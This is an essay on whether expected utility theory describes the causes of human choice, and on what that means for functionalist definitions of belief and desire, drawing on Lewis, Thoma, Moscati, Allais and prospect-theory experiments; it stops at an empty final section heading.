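# Does decision theory describe the causes of human choice, and when does an agent approximately instantiate it?

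## Expected utility theory and the definition of belief and desire by their roles

Decision theory is the study of how people choose between courses of action, and how they ought to choose, especially when they are unsure of the outcomes. Bradley (2014), in *Decision Theory*, includes both questions in his definition of the field. The standard version of decision theory is expected utility theory, on which a rational agent picks the act with the best average result, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, describes how theorists have applied it to the demand for insurance, voter turnout and the decisions of judges.

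Many philosophers think that beliefs and desires are, roughly, the states in a person that play the roles expected utility theory assigns to its probabilities and values. If these philosophers are right, then facts about how people actually come to choose bear on which beliefs and desires people have, and perhaps on whether they have any.

### An umbrella decision

Ana is leaving for work and has to decide whether to carry an umbrella. She gives rain a credence of 0.3. A credence is a degree of belief, which theorists represent by a number from 0 (certainty that something is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Each possible outcome also has a utility for her, a number for how strongly she favours it. She likes a dry walk with free hands best and a soaking least. Carrying the umbrella is a small nuisance in either weather, but it prevents a soaking.

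| | Rain (credence 0.3) | Dry (credence 0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | 6 | 8 | 7.4 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 7.0 |

The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For Ana:

EU(carry) = 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 8 = 7.4

EU(leave) = 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.0

Carrying has the higher expected utility, so according to the theory she should carry the umbrella. Her choice should also vary with her credence in rain, *p*. Carrying scores 6*p* + 8(1 − *p*) and leaving scores 10(1 − *p*), which are equal at *p* = 0.25. She should carry the umbrella if *p* is higher than that and leave it if *p* is lower. A forecast that reduced her credence to 0.2 would therefore change her decision, because carrying would score 7.6 and leaving would score 8.0.

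The zero point and unit of the utilities are arbitrary, like those of a thermometer. If all four utilities are doubled and increased by 1, the scores become 15.8 and 15.0, and the same act still scores higher. The relative distances between the utilities do matter. If a soaking is worth 5 to Ana instead of 0, the outcomes keep their order from best to worst, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher score, at 8.5. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* makes the same point with a different umbrella case.

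The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, and later the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, proposed using gambles to measure such distances. An experimenter offers Ana a lottery between her best outcome and her worst, and adjusts the odds until she likes the lottery as much as a dry walk with an umbrella in her hand. If that happens when the chance of the best outcome is 0.8, the walk with the umbrella is eight tenths of the way up her scale, which is what the 8 in the table means. The method does not let us compare Ana's 8 with anyone else's.

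### What a representation theorem proves

The lottery method assumes that Ana values a gamble at its expected utility. A representation theorem removes that assumption. It is a proof that an agent whose preferences obey certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility.

One of the axioms is transitivity, which requires that if Ana likes tea at least as well as coffee, and coffee at least as well as juice, then she likes tea at least as well as juice. The usual defence is that people who break it can lose money and gain nothing. If Ana strictly prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, she will pay a little to swap her juice for coffee, a little more to swap the coffee for tea, and a little more to get the juice back.

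Another axiom, independence, requires that the choice between two gambles not depend on any part they share. If Ana prefers tea to coffee, she should also prefer a ticket that gives her tea on heads and juice on tails to one that gives her coffee on heads and juice on tails. She can ignore the juice because both tickets give it on tails.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved their theorem in 1944 for lotteries with known probabilities. Its four axioms are transitivity, independence, completeness (the agent can compare any two options) and continuity (roughly, any outcome, however bad, can be worth risking if its probability is low enough). An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if utilities can be assigned to outcomes so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. These utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

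In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage went further by not taking probabilities as given. He started from an agent's preferences among acts, treating each act as a list of what would happen in each state of the world. From these preferences he derived both a utility function and a single probability function, which on the standard interpretation represents the agent's credences. His axioms require the agent to have preferences over every possible pairing of outcomes with states, including acts that no one could perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of an act that results in a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

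The theorems show only that the agent *can be described as* maximising expected utility. The proofs don't imply that Ana multiplied 0.3 by 6, or that some state of her brain corresponds to the 0.3. Many writers have nonetheless taken the theorems to show that a person's choices can determine her credences and utilities. Elliott (2021) denies this in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*.

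### Judging a choice and explaining it

Suppose that Ana has exactly the credences and utilities in the table but leaves the umbrella at home. Ana has made a mistake if expected utility theory is normative, meaning an account of how people should choose, whereas the theory is wrong about this case if it is descriptive, meaning an account of how people do choose. Expected utility theory makes wrong predictions in many real situations, but that doesn't settle whether people should follow it.

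People who use the theory descriptively may have either of two aims. An economist may want only to predict correctly what people will buy, whether or not the theory resembles anything in their heads. A psychologist who wants to know why Ana took the umbrella is looking for the process that led to her choice, so a formula that only predicts the choice is not enough.

Thoma also describes an interpretive use of decision theory, in which the theorist infers from a person's actions the beliefs and desires that would make sense of them. This use requires the normative and descriptive theories to agree to some extent, because the interpreter assumes that people are at least roughly rational and uses this assumption as a guide to what is going on in them. Whether the interpreter is entitled to do this depends partly on what a belief is.

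### States with the right causes and effects

According to functionalism, a leading view in the philosophy of mind, a state is a belief or a pain because of its functional role, meaning its typical causes and effects, whatever it is made of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple account of pain as an example. Pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, a belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire to be rid of the state and, unless some stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. If a certain kind of nerve activity plays this role in humans, then that activity is pain in humans, though something else might play the role in a creature with a different constitution.

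Functionalism succeeded behaviourism. Philosophical behaviourists tried to equate each mental state with a tendency to behave in some way, so believing that it will rain might be a tendency to carry an umbrella. But a person who enjoys getting wet can expect rain and go out without one. If Ana's credence stays at 0.3 but a soaking is worth 9 to her, leaving the umbrella scores 9.7 and taking it scores 7.4. A credence has a characteristic effect on behaviour only in combination with desires, and desires depend on beliefs in the same way.

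That looks like a circle, since one would have to define belief by means of desire and desire by means of belief. The American philosopher David Lewis, adapting a technique of Ramsey's, showed how to define both at once. First write down everything the chosen theory implies about how mental states arise and what they lead to. Then replace each mental word with a variable, and assert that there are states that stand in the relations described. A toy theory of umbrellas would become:

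There are states *x* and *y* such that dark clouds and gloomy forecasts tend to produce *x*, and *x* and *y* together tend to make the person pick up an umbrella.

The sentence no longer contains any mental words. If Ana has a pair of states that fit it, then *x* is her belief that it will rain and *y* is her desire to stay dry. Many pairs of states could fit a theory this simple, so a real definition would need a far richer one. The method does not determine which theory to start from.

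### Lewis's 1974 claim

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) asked how the physical facts about a person determine the mental ones. To pose the question, he imagined an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man named Karl, including the charges of his particles and what would have happened had things been otherwise, and who has to work out what Karl believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Lewis answered that the physical facts determine the mental ones through a general theory of persons that everyone already shares, which describes how beliefs, desires and meanings normally relate to one another, to what people perceive and to what they do.

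Lewis listed six principles of this shared theory. One of them, the Rationalization Principle, requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis hoped to state this principle in terms of expected utility. Karl's behavior at a given moment should have at least as much expected utility as anything else he might do then, given the beliefs and desires that the interpreter ascribes to him.

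Lewis thought that decision theory, without its frills, was "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons", and that it set out systematically what follows from platitudes about belief, desire and choice. He agreed that defining belief by specialised scientific findings would change the subject, but he did not count decision theory as such a finding. An obvious objection is that ordinary people have never heard of expected utility, so it can hardly belong to common sense. Elliott, who defends a view close to Lewis's, compares decision theory with grammar. Speakers follow complicated grammatical rules that they could not state and might not recognise if a linguist stated them.

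The comparison helps answer the charge of unfamiliarity, but it helps less in defending the exact formula. Everyone would agree that Ana is more inclined to carry her umbrella the more likely she thinks rain is, and the more she minds getting wet. Expected utility theory fits both platitudes, but so do some of its rivals. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory in which people may give extra weight to the worse possibilities. In a simple version, Ana would square the probability of the better weather before using it, and would then carry the umbrella whenever her credence in rain exceeded about 0.13, rather than the standard theory's 0.25. Common sense doesn't settle which threshold is right. Lewis's argument therefore supports the claim that the shared theory is *something like* expected utility theory, which is roughly how Elliott puts it.

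Even in that weaker form, the claim changes what follows if the theory is false. Lewis's theory of persons defines its own terms: a set of states counts as someone's beliefs, desires and meanings if and only if it more or less conforms to the theory's principles. Lewis separately made the factual claim that nearly every human being has such a set. If that claim were badly false, it would follow from the definition that people lack beliefs and desires, whereas rain would still exist if meteorologists were wrong about its causes. Lewis accepted that Karl might have no beliefs or desires.

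Few people will want to draw that conclusion. One way to resist it is to deny that decision theory is the core of common-sense psychology, so that its failure would not undermine belief. Another is to say that a belief's role includes responding to evidence as well as guiding choice. Ana's confidence that it will rain should rise when she sees dark clouds, and a state that responded properly to evidence might count as a belief even if it guided her choices poorly. A third is to require only an approximate fit. Lewis used the words "more or less", and Elliott says "Close enough is good enough", because any psychological theory gives up some realism to gain simplicity and generality, and a definition can tolerate that.

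The definition can also allow for individuals whose behaviour does not conform to the theory. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis compares Karl with a pocket calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. A certain hardware state is the state of having a particular number stored in register 17 because of what that state generally does in calculators of that model. A defective machine may go into the same state without the usual effects and still have the number in its register. Likewise, a state of Karl's might be a desire for fame because of the role such a state plays in most human beings, even if it does something odd in him. On this version, the theory has to be roughly right about people in general, so one eccentric cannot refute it, but Lewis insisted that the exceptions could not be too common.

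### Causes of the act and effects of the act

The word "causal" already has a settled meaning in decision theory, where it refers to a way of evaluating acts rather than to the causes of an agent's choices. Causal decision theory and its rival, evidential decision theory, differ over which probabilities an agent should use to evaluate an act. Evidential decision theory uses the probability of each outcome given that the agent performs the act, so an act can score well merely because it is a sign of good outcomes. Causal decision theory counts only what the act would bring about.

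Evidential and causal decision theory give different answers to Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take a closed box alone, or take it together with an open box that holds a thousand dollars. A predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if she expected the agent to take it alone, and nothing otherwise. Suppose she is right nine times in ten whichever way the agent chooses, and let dollars stand in for utilities. On the evidential calculation, taking one box is worth 900,000 and taking both is worth 101,000. A causal theorist replies that the million is already either there or not, so taking both boxes is worth exactly a thousand more, whatever credence the agent gives to its being there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces the long dispute that followed. The dispute makes no difference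 in Ana's case, because taking her umbrella neither affects the weather nor is a sign of it.

Causal and evidential decision theorists disagree about what an agent should take into account, which is a separate question from what caused the agent to act. In Newcomb's problem, a man might take both boxes out of habit. He does what causal decision theory recommends, but his credences and utilities didn't cause his choice. A woman might take only the closed box because she calculated the evidential expected utilities and acted on the result. Her credences and utilities caused her choice, even though it goes against causal decision theory.

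If beliefs and desires are whatever plays the roles that decision theory describes, it matters whether the theory correctly describes the causes of human choice, which is largely a question for experiment. Ana might never weigh anything, and just pick up her umbrella whenever her phone shows a picture of a cloud. If the phone shows the cloud exactly when the chance of rain exceeds 0.25, her choices on ordinary mornings will match the theory perfectly. A psychologist could still discover the habit by changing the picture without changing the forecast.

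The psychologist's discovery would not settle how true the theory must be. She would know how Ana comes to carry the umbrella but might still wonder whether Ana has a credence of 0.3 in rain. The answer depends on how closely, and in which respects, a person's states must match the theory to count as the beliefs and desires it describes. It also depends on whether a near-realisation, a set of states that stand in almost the right relations, is enough.

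## Three readings of the theory: mental causes, patterns of choice, or useful fiction

A psychologist who changes the picture on Ana's phone without changing the forecast is testing a claim about causes. Anyone who takes expected utility theory to describe how people come to act makes several such claims at once. A graph can set them out, with each arrow running from a cause to its effect:

evidence → credences → ranking of acts → act

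utilities → ranking of acts

Evidence shapes Ana's credences, her credences and utilities together determine how she ranks the two acts, and she does the one she ranks higher. There is no arrow from utilities to credences, so Ana shouldn't think rain less likely because she dreads it. Nor does an arrow run directly from evidence to act, so a forecast should affect what she does only by affecting how likely she thinks rain is.

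An intervention changes one variable from outside and disturbs nothing else, except whatever that variable affects. Suppose Ana starts with a credence of 0.2 in rain, at which leaving the umbrella wins by 0.4. If the graph is right, interventions should have these results:

| Intervention | What should follow | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence: the forecast gets gloomier | Her credence rises, and she takes the umbrella if it passes 0.25 | Utilities |
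| Credence in rain: from 0.2 to 0.3 | Carrying now wins by 7.4 to 7.0, and she takes the umbrella | Utilities |
| Utility of a soaking: from 0 to −5 | Carrying now wins by 7.6 to 7.0, and she takes the umbrella | Credence |
| Ranking: carrying moves to the top by some other means | She takes the umbrella | Credence and utilities |
| Act: a neighbour puts the umbrella in her hand | She walks out with it | Credence, utilities and ranking |

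Suppose that raising Ana's credence to 0.3 also made her hate getting soaked more. She would still take the umbrella, but the graph would be inaccurate because it would lack an arrow from her credence to her utilities. A smaller rise, from 0.2 to 0.24, should narrow the gap in expected utility between the two acts from 0.4 to 0.08 without changing what she does. If Ana merely follows the cloud picture, changing her credence while the picture stays the same will not affect her choice.

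The graph follows Daniel Bernoulli's eighteenth-century version of the theory, in which a person starts with utilities and probabilities and works out which gamble is best. Moscati (2023), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, separates this from von Neumann and Morgenstern's version, which starts with preferences between gambles. In their version, the utility numbers play no part in producing the choice. Someone who accepts only their version is committed to just the graph's last arrow, from ranking to act.

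### Preferences as real inner states

Mentalists think that preferences, credences and utilities are real states of a person that cause choices. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, compare them with electrons, which nobody observes directly either. They argue that the best theories of economic decision-making could be true only if something played the roles of preference and belief. In any normal science, they say, people should provisionally accept whatever the best theories require, unless they have independent reasons to doubt those theories. Since economics is, in their view, a normal science, economists should provisionally treat preferences and beliefs as real. A utility function need not represent a desire exactly, just as a physicist's model need not represent every detail of a planet.

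Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, holds more specifically that a preference is a total comparative evaluation. Ana prefers carrying the umbrella if she judges it better than leaving it, taking into account everything she considers relevant. Hausman also regards the theory of rational choice as a reformulation of the everyday explanations people give of one another.

Mentalism makes a practical difference when several explanations fit the same choices. Dietrich and List use an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who would take the largest apple at home takes the medium one when his host offers three sizes, and the small one when the large apple is gone. He might be following a rule of politeness, seeking approval, or acting on complicated preferences about apples in company. These explanations can all predict the same choices at the table, but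 they imply different answers if someone asks him why, and perhaps different behaviour on other occasions. So there is something to learn about the guest beyond what he chose, though the example doesn't show that it is a utility function.

### Preferences as summaries of choices

On the behavioural reading, "Ana prefers carrying the umbrella" means that she chooses to carry it, or would if she had the choice. The economist Paul Samuelson began this tradition, known as revealed preference theory, in 1938. *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences* (Vredenburgh 2023) quotes the economist Ken Binmore's warning against the "Causal Utility Fallacy" of thinking that a person picks an option because its utility is higher. In Binmore's view, theorists assign the option a higher utility because the person picks it.

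If Binmore is right, the last arrow of the graph disappears, because the ranking only summarises the acts, and the credences and utilities only summarise the ranking. An experimenter can still change the forecast and watch what Ana does, but her credence is not a separate state that the experimenter could raise.

This reading is attractive because it applies so broadly. People choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of obligation or after long thought, and researchers have also applied decision theory to rats and pigeons. A theory of consistent choice can cover all of these cases, whatever process produces the choice. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the reading on these grounds but concedes that the theorist has to describe the options in a way that fits the chooser's beliefs about them. Otherwise a change of belief would look like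 inconsistency.

Some economists adopt the behavioural reading because they think choices are the only proper evidence in economics. Dietrich and List point out that the reading doesn't follow from that premise. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. An economist could likewise accept only choices as evidence and still use them to learn about states of mind.

### Acting "as if"

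In 1948 the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage offered a different defence of expected utility theory. They wrote that people "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility", and that it doesn't matter whether anyone consciously does so. On this reading the theorist keeps the whole graph as a model without claiming that it describes a process in anyone's head. She may even think the process is fictional, as long as the model predicts or organises the choices.

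Many economists read expected utility theory as an as-if model. Psychologically minded economists often contrast it with their own models, which they say describe how people actually decide. Moscati replies that their models are as-if models too. His main example is cumulative prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed to fit choices that violate expected utility theory. In it, people value gains and losses relative to a reference point and distort probabilities, for example by treating a 0.5 chance as 0.25. To follow the theory literally, a person would have to add up probabilities, distort the sums, subtract them from one another, multiply the results by values and add again. People find much simpler arithmetic hard, and nobody reports doing these calculations before a choice such as buying a lottery ticket.

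Moscati applies the same test to the priority heuristic, which the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues proposed as a realistic shortcut. Suppose one gamble offers a 10 per cent chance of $120 and otherwise nothing, and another offers a 15 per cent chance of $50 and otherwise $5. The chooser first compares the worst outcomes. They differ by $5, which is less than a tenth of the top prize, so she compares the probabilities of those outcomes. These differ by 5 percentage points, less than the required 10, so she compares the best outcomes and takes the gamble with the $120 prize. But according to Gigerenzer and his colleagues, people use the heuristic only when the larger average payoff is less than twice the smaller. To know that the heuristic applies, the chooser would have to work out that the averages are $12 and $11.75, and a shortcut ought to make that kind of calculation unnecessary.

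Perhaps the mind does these calculations unconsciously. Moscati thinks this is just a less transparent way of calling the model "as if", because the only evidence for the hidden calculations is that they fit the choices. His appeal to arithmetic is weak, because difficulty with written sums is poor evidence about what the brain can calculate unconsciously. Linguists, for example, infer from the pattern of children's mistakes that children have mental structures for grammar that no child could report. Moscati is right that choices alone would not distinguish a hidden calculation from a useful fiction, but interventions on separate parts of the graph might.

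Moscati's second argument is that respectable theories of choice conflict, so no one can consistently accept as real everything they require. Some use preferences and no heuristics, others use heuristics and no preferences, and psychologists outside economics appeal to personality, intelligence and passing emotions. Moscati therefore recommends antirealism about the hidden parts of these models, meaning that theorists should not take a model's success as a reason to believe that its hidden parts exist. He limits this recommendation to decision theory in its present state and allows that later discoveries could change it.

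This weakens Dietrich and List's argument rather than refuting it. Their conclusion is conditional on there being no independent reason to doubt the theories, and the lack of an agreed theory is such a reason. A mentalist could still rely on what the leading theories have in common. Expected utility theory and prospect theory both include some valuation of outcomes and some response to their likelihood, though heuristic theories need not include either.

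Moscati rejects behaviourism. He thinks theorists need to reason about how a person's choices would differ if her preferences or utilities were different, which they could hardly do if those words merely redescribed her choices. He suggests calling his position "as-if mentalism". On this view, the interventions in Ana's table change variables in a fictional account of her. They may help a theorist predict her choices, but the variables need not correspond to anything in Ana.

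### Thoma's argument from finely described outcomes

Thoma agrees with mentalists that beliefs and desires cause actions and that citing them is a good way to explain what people do. But she denies that the preferences in decision-theoretic models are states of this kind.

In her first example, she drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, although both are in the house on both days. Her flatmate can easily explain that she prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to stay calm for an important meeting on the second day. Suppose he tries to model her choices with two outcomes, "Johanna drinks coffee" and "Johanna drinks tea". She isn't indifferent between them, since on each day she would have chosen the same drink even if he had misplaced it. So in this model she strictly prefers coffee to tea and tea to coffee, which no consistent preference relation allows. Saying that her preferences changed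 overnight would avoid the inconsistency but misdescribe what happened.

The flatmate can restore consistency by describing the outcomes in more detail, so that drinking coffee before an important meeting is a different outcome from drinking it on a quiet day. To cover other mornings, he will have to add how good the coffee is, whether the milk is running low, whether she is late and whether a tea drinker she wants to impress is present. The description of an outcome has to include everything that could change her choice in the situations he wants to model. Ana's table has the same limitation. If she always leaves the umbrella behind when carrying a heavy parcel, "a dry walk with an umbrella" is too coarse a description.

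The preferences in the model are now preferences between these long descriptions. A mentalist who takes these preferences to be real states must say that the coffee drinker has an attitude to drinking this coffee, on a day with no meeting, with enough milk left, and so on. Thoma objects that such an attitude would explain very little. If a child swaps one picture card for another and says she did it "because I preferred it", the adults learn almost nothing, because they wanted to know whether the new card was prettier or completed a set. Describing every feature of the card doesn't help, because they still can't tell whether she chose the card because of a given feature or in spite of it. A liking for pretty cards, however, would explain this swap and many others.

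Her other objection is that people often have no attitude to the fully described outcome. A tired woman thinks of delicious coffee and makes some. She would have stopped herself if there had been a meeting, so her choices over time are perfectly consistent, but she has never compared the full outcomes. Some psychological theories describe choice in a similar way. In decision field theory, a person attends to one aspect of an option at a time, keeps a running evaluation, and chooses when it reaches a threshold. This may happen before she has considered every aspect that could have mattered.

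Thoma argues that such a choice need not be flawed. The woman makes coffee intentionally and for a reason, its taste. She will leave the house five minutes later than if she had made tea, but she does not intend this. Coffee may also best serve her desires on balance. If the theory describes mental states, it therefore fails to apply to many rational choices and fits mainly those that follow unusually thorough deliberation. The same problem arises for utilities and probabilities, since these models assign them to the same fine-grained descriptions.

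### How a mentalist can answer

According to *Reply to Hausman*, Hausman answers that the theory's requirements are idealisations, which can be justified for a particular task. For example, a model of ordinary mornings can leave out meetings. Its outcomes are then just coffee and tea, and people plainly do have attitudes to those. The paper, by one of the critics he was answering, grants that this is often legitimate. But as Thoma had already pointed out, such a model stops applying on the morning of a meeting.

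A mentalist can accept that consequence. On Michael Strevens's account, a good explanation leaves out factors that make no difference to what it explains, and on most mornings there is no meeting that could affect the choice. The mentalist still needs to say how a liking for coffee and a wish to stay calm combine when both matter, and standard decision theory has no rule for that. But this gap in the theory is no reason to think that graded beliefs and desires are unreal. Thoma herself does not find graded beliefs and desires about coarsely described things generally implausible.

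The remaining dispute is over the ranking in the middle of the graph. A mentalist may say that people's choices could not stay consistent across so many considerations unless they weighed those considerations. Thoma replies that learning or evolution could have removed the inconsistent habits. Even where people do weigh considerations unconsciously, she sees no need for an intermediate attitude, since the weighing could produce the choice directly. Her reply is persuasive if the ranking does nothing except cause that one choice. But if Ana is disappointed to find her umbrella missing, turns at once to her second-best option and can say how close the decision was, a single ranking would explain all three reactions more simply than separate explanations would.

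### Whether a pattern of choice can be a cause

Binmore and Hausman agree that a behavioural preference cannot causally explain a choice, though only Hausman counts this against the behavioural reading. Vredenburgh argues that a behavioural preference can causally explain a choice. She treats it as a disposition to make the same choice whenever a certain type of situation arises, and she assumes that one thing causally explains another if changing the first would change the second.

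Her example is the economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Two groups of agents live on a grid. Each agent stays put if at least some threshold share of its neighbours, say 40 per cent, belong to its own group, and otherwise moves to the nearest free place where the threshold is met. When the groups are about the same size and everyone has the same threshold, a threshold above one third produces a segregated pattern and a lower one does not. Changing the agents' dispositions therefore changes the pattern, although the model contains no psychology. Vredenburgh adds that including psychology might make the explanation worse. Some residents may move because of racism, others because of unease or a mild wish for familiar company. If they all move under the same conditions, their motives don't affect the pattern, and an explanation that leaves those motives out is more general.

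She thinks behavioural explanations also work well when people's surroundings mainly determine what they do, as when competition forces a firm to seek profit. She thinks the same is true when researchers cannot separate an agent's contribution from that of its environment.

Vredenburgh's argument succeeds for patterns across many people, but she allows that the behavioural theorist may have to give up good causal explanations of single choices, because information about the person's state of mind is often available and explains more. A disposition to carry an umbrella when rain is likely enough may help to explain why many people carry umbrellas on grey mornings, but it is a poor explanation of why Ana took hers today. Interventions are also a difficulty, because any practical way of changing a disposition, such as an education programme, would work through people's beliefs and feelings,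 and might lower some thresholds while raising others. Vredenburgh responds that an intervention need only be logically possible, as when people reason about how the tides would change if the moon were elsewhere.

A functionalist will object that a disposition with such regular causes and effects is a mental state, loosely described. Vredenburgh answers that functionalism attributes minds too freely, but this will not persuade anyone who shares Lewis's view of belief. Even if the functionalist is right, a disposition to take the umbrella when rain is likely combines what Ana believes with what she wants, so finding it would not by itself reveal a credence or a utility.

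### Defining belief and desire under each reading

Lewis's definition picks out beliefs and desires by their causes and effects, so it needs the mentalist reading or something close to it. If Thoma is right, the definition would have to change but could be kept. The causal roles that define these states would come from the ordinary psychology of coarse likes, wishes and beliefs, and decision theory would help an observer find the patterns of choice from which to infer them. Decision theory would no longer be the core of the common-sense theory of persons, which is what Lewis took it to be.

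A theorist who holds the as-if reading cannot use the theory to define desires, because she takes no view on whether the word "utility" refers to anything. She could stipulate that having credences and utilities just means making the choices the model predicts, but that would be a form of the behavioural reading.

On the behavioural reading, the theory defines credences and utilities, but not as causes: to have a credence of 0.3 is to choose in ways that the number helps to summarise. If Ana merely obeys the picture on her phone, and the picture is reliable, she can have the same credences and utilities as a careful planner. A pigeon with consistent habits can also have credences and utilities. Inconsistent choices would be a problem for both this definition and Lewis's, but only Lewis's could fail to apply to someone whose choices are perfectly consistent.

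## What experiments show about the causes of human choice

People's choices are not perfectly consistent. The French economist Maurice Allais made the point in 1953 with two pairs of gambles, which are easiest to compare if each is a draw of one ticket from a hundred:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
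| Gamble C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Gamble D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people prefer A to B, because they would hate to lose a certain million, and D to C, because both are long shots and D has the bigger prize. But the two pairs differ only in the last column, where A pays the same as B and C pays the same as D. By the independence axiom, anyone who picks A should therefore also pick C. If *u* stands for utility, preferring A to B implies (after removing the shared 0.89*u*($1m) from both sides) that

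0.11*u*($1m) > 0.10*u*($5m) + 0.01*u*($0)

Preferring D to C implies the opposite, so no utilities fit both choices.

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave a similar pair of problems to 156 money managers, with prizes that depended on the next day's change in the Dow Jones index. In the first problem, 68 per cent preferred a sure $25,000 to an option that paid $25,000 if the change was below 30 points, nothing if it was between 30 and 35, and $75,000 if it was higher. The second problem was the same except that both options paid nothing if the change was below 30 points, and 77 per cent chose the option that could pay $75,000. Fifty-three per cent of the managers made this inconsistent pair of choices. The problems included no probabilities, so the pattern doesn't depend on how people read printed percentages.

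A defender of expected utility theory could say that getting nothing after turning down a sure million is a worse outcome than getting nothing from a long shot. That would make the Allais choices consistent with the theory, but it requires the long outcome descriptions that Thoma criticises. Even without this defence, credences and utilities could still cause people's choices. The Allais choices show that if such states exist, many people don't combine them as the formula requires.

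### Prospect theory

*Prospect theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) replaces utility with a value function *v* and probability with a weighting function *w*. The value function flattens on both sides of a reference point, which is usually what the person has now, so the difference between winning $100 and $200 matters more than the difference between winning $1,100 and $1,200. It is also steeper for losses than for gains. The weighting function rises steeply near 0 and near 1 and more gently in between, so raising the chance of a prize from 0.9 to 1 has more effect than raising it from 0.6 to 0.7.

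In the 1992 version, the weight on a gain is *w*(the chance of winning at least that much) minus *w*(the chance of winning more). Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that $1 million has a value of 1 and $5 million a value of 1.3, and that *w*(0.10) = 0.19, *w*(0.11) = 0.20 and *w*(0.99) = 0.91. Then:

A = 1

B = 0.19 × 1.3 + (0.91 − 0.19) × 1 = 0.967

C = 0.20 × 1 = 0.20

D = 0.19 × 1.3 = 0.247

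This person chooses A and D, as many people do. With the true probabilities in place of the weights, B would score 1.02 and beat A. The weighting function leads to the choice of A and D because the weight falls by 0.09 when the probability drops from 1 to 0.99, but by only 0.01 when it drops from 0.11 to 0.10.

Prospect theory therefore still treats credences and utilities as causes of how a person ranks acts, but it changes how they combine. It also adds the wording of the problem as a cause, because wording can move the reference point. People often choose differently when an experimenter describes a result as a loss instead of a forgone gain, even though their evidence and the outcomes are the same.

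Some findings that Tversky and Kahneman review raise doubts about credences themselves. Daniel Ellsberg observed in 1961 that people would rather bet on an urn with equal numbers of red and green balls than on one with unknown proportions. Someone who has this preference whichever colour wins seems to have a credence below 0.5 in drawing red from the unknown urn and a credence below 0.5 in drawing green, though the two should add up to 1. People would also often rather bet on events in a field they know well than on chance events of matching probability. Their choices seem to depend on where a probability comes from as well as how high it is.

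The choices behind prospect theory have held up well. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, gave the original problems, with updated sums of money, to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages. The results matched the 1979 findings for 94 per cent of the problems and for 12 of the 13 comparisons between problems, though the effects were often weaker. The comparison that failed tested whether people's attitude to risk reverses when gains become losses, and participants split about evenly on both of its problems. Prospect theory could account for 91 per cent of all the choices, but that figure is high partly because any choices that fit expected utility theory also fit some version of prospect theory.

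### Ten thousand gambles

Allais-type problems are designed to trip up expected utility theory, so they are a poor guide to how often it fails. Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, over thirty times as many as the largest earlier dataset. They did not rely on the utility curves that economists had proposed. They fixed the arithmetic of each theory and let a neural network search for the curves that predicted best, so that a poor result would count against the theory and not against one choice of curve. They then checked how often each theory picked out the gamble that most people chose, using problems that the network had not seen:

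| Theory | What it allows | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Any utility function | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory | Any utility and weighting functions | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | Two utility and two weighting functions, which it blends to suit the pair of gambles | 84.15% |
| Unconstrained network | Any effect of one gamble on the value of the other | 84.81% |

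Expected utility theory did surprisingly well by this measure. Weighting the probabilities added less than one percentage point. Letting a gamble's value depend on the gamble next to it helped more, and most of that improvement came from including the other gamble's prizes. The data suggest that the value people give to a prize depends partly on what else is available, whereas in the graph an agent's utilities stay the same whatever the options are.

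The mixture model is easier to interpret than the unconstrained network. One of its two utility functions treats gains and losses alike, and the other gives losses more weight. One of its two probability weighting functions leaves probabilities nearly unchanged, and the other exaggerates small ones. Peterson and colleagues built the model on the hypothesis that people use different strategies for different problems. Alternatively, everyone may use a single strategy that no one has yet described, and these four functions may approximate it.

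Peterson and colleagues recruited participants online through Amazon Mechanical Turk. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* (2024) compares these participants' choices with laboratory choices by 446 people on 150 problems. The online choices were closer to an even split, even when one gamble was plainly better, which looks like inattention. The mixture model has a special rule for such pairs, so part of its advantage may come from modelling inattention.

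Similar gaps appear outside gambling. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) analysed over 90,000 choices in more than 2,400 two-player games, and a neural network again predicted the choices better than the leading theories did.

### What people look at before they choose

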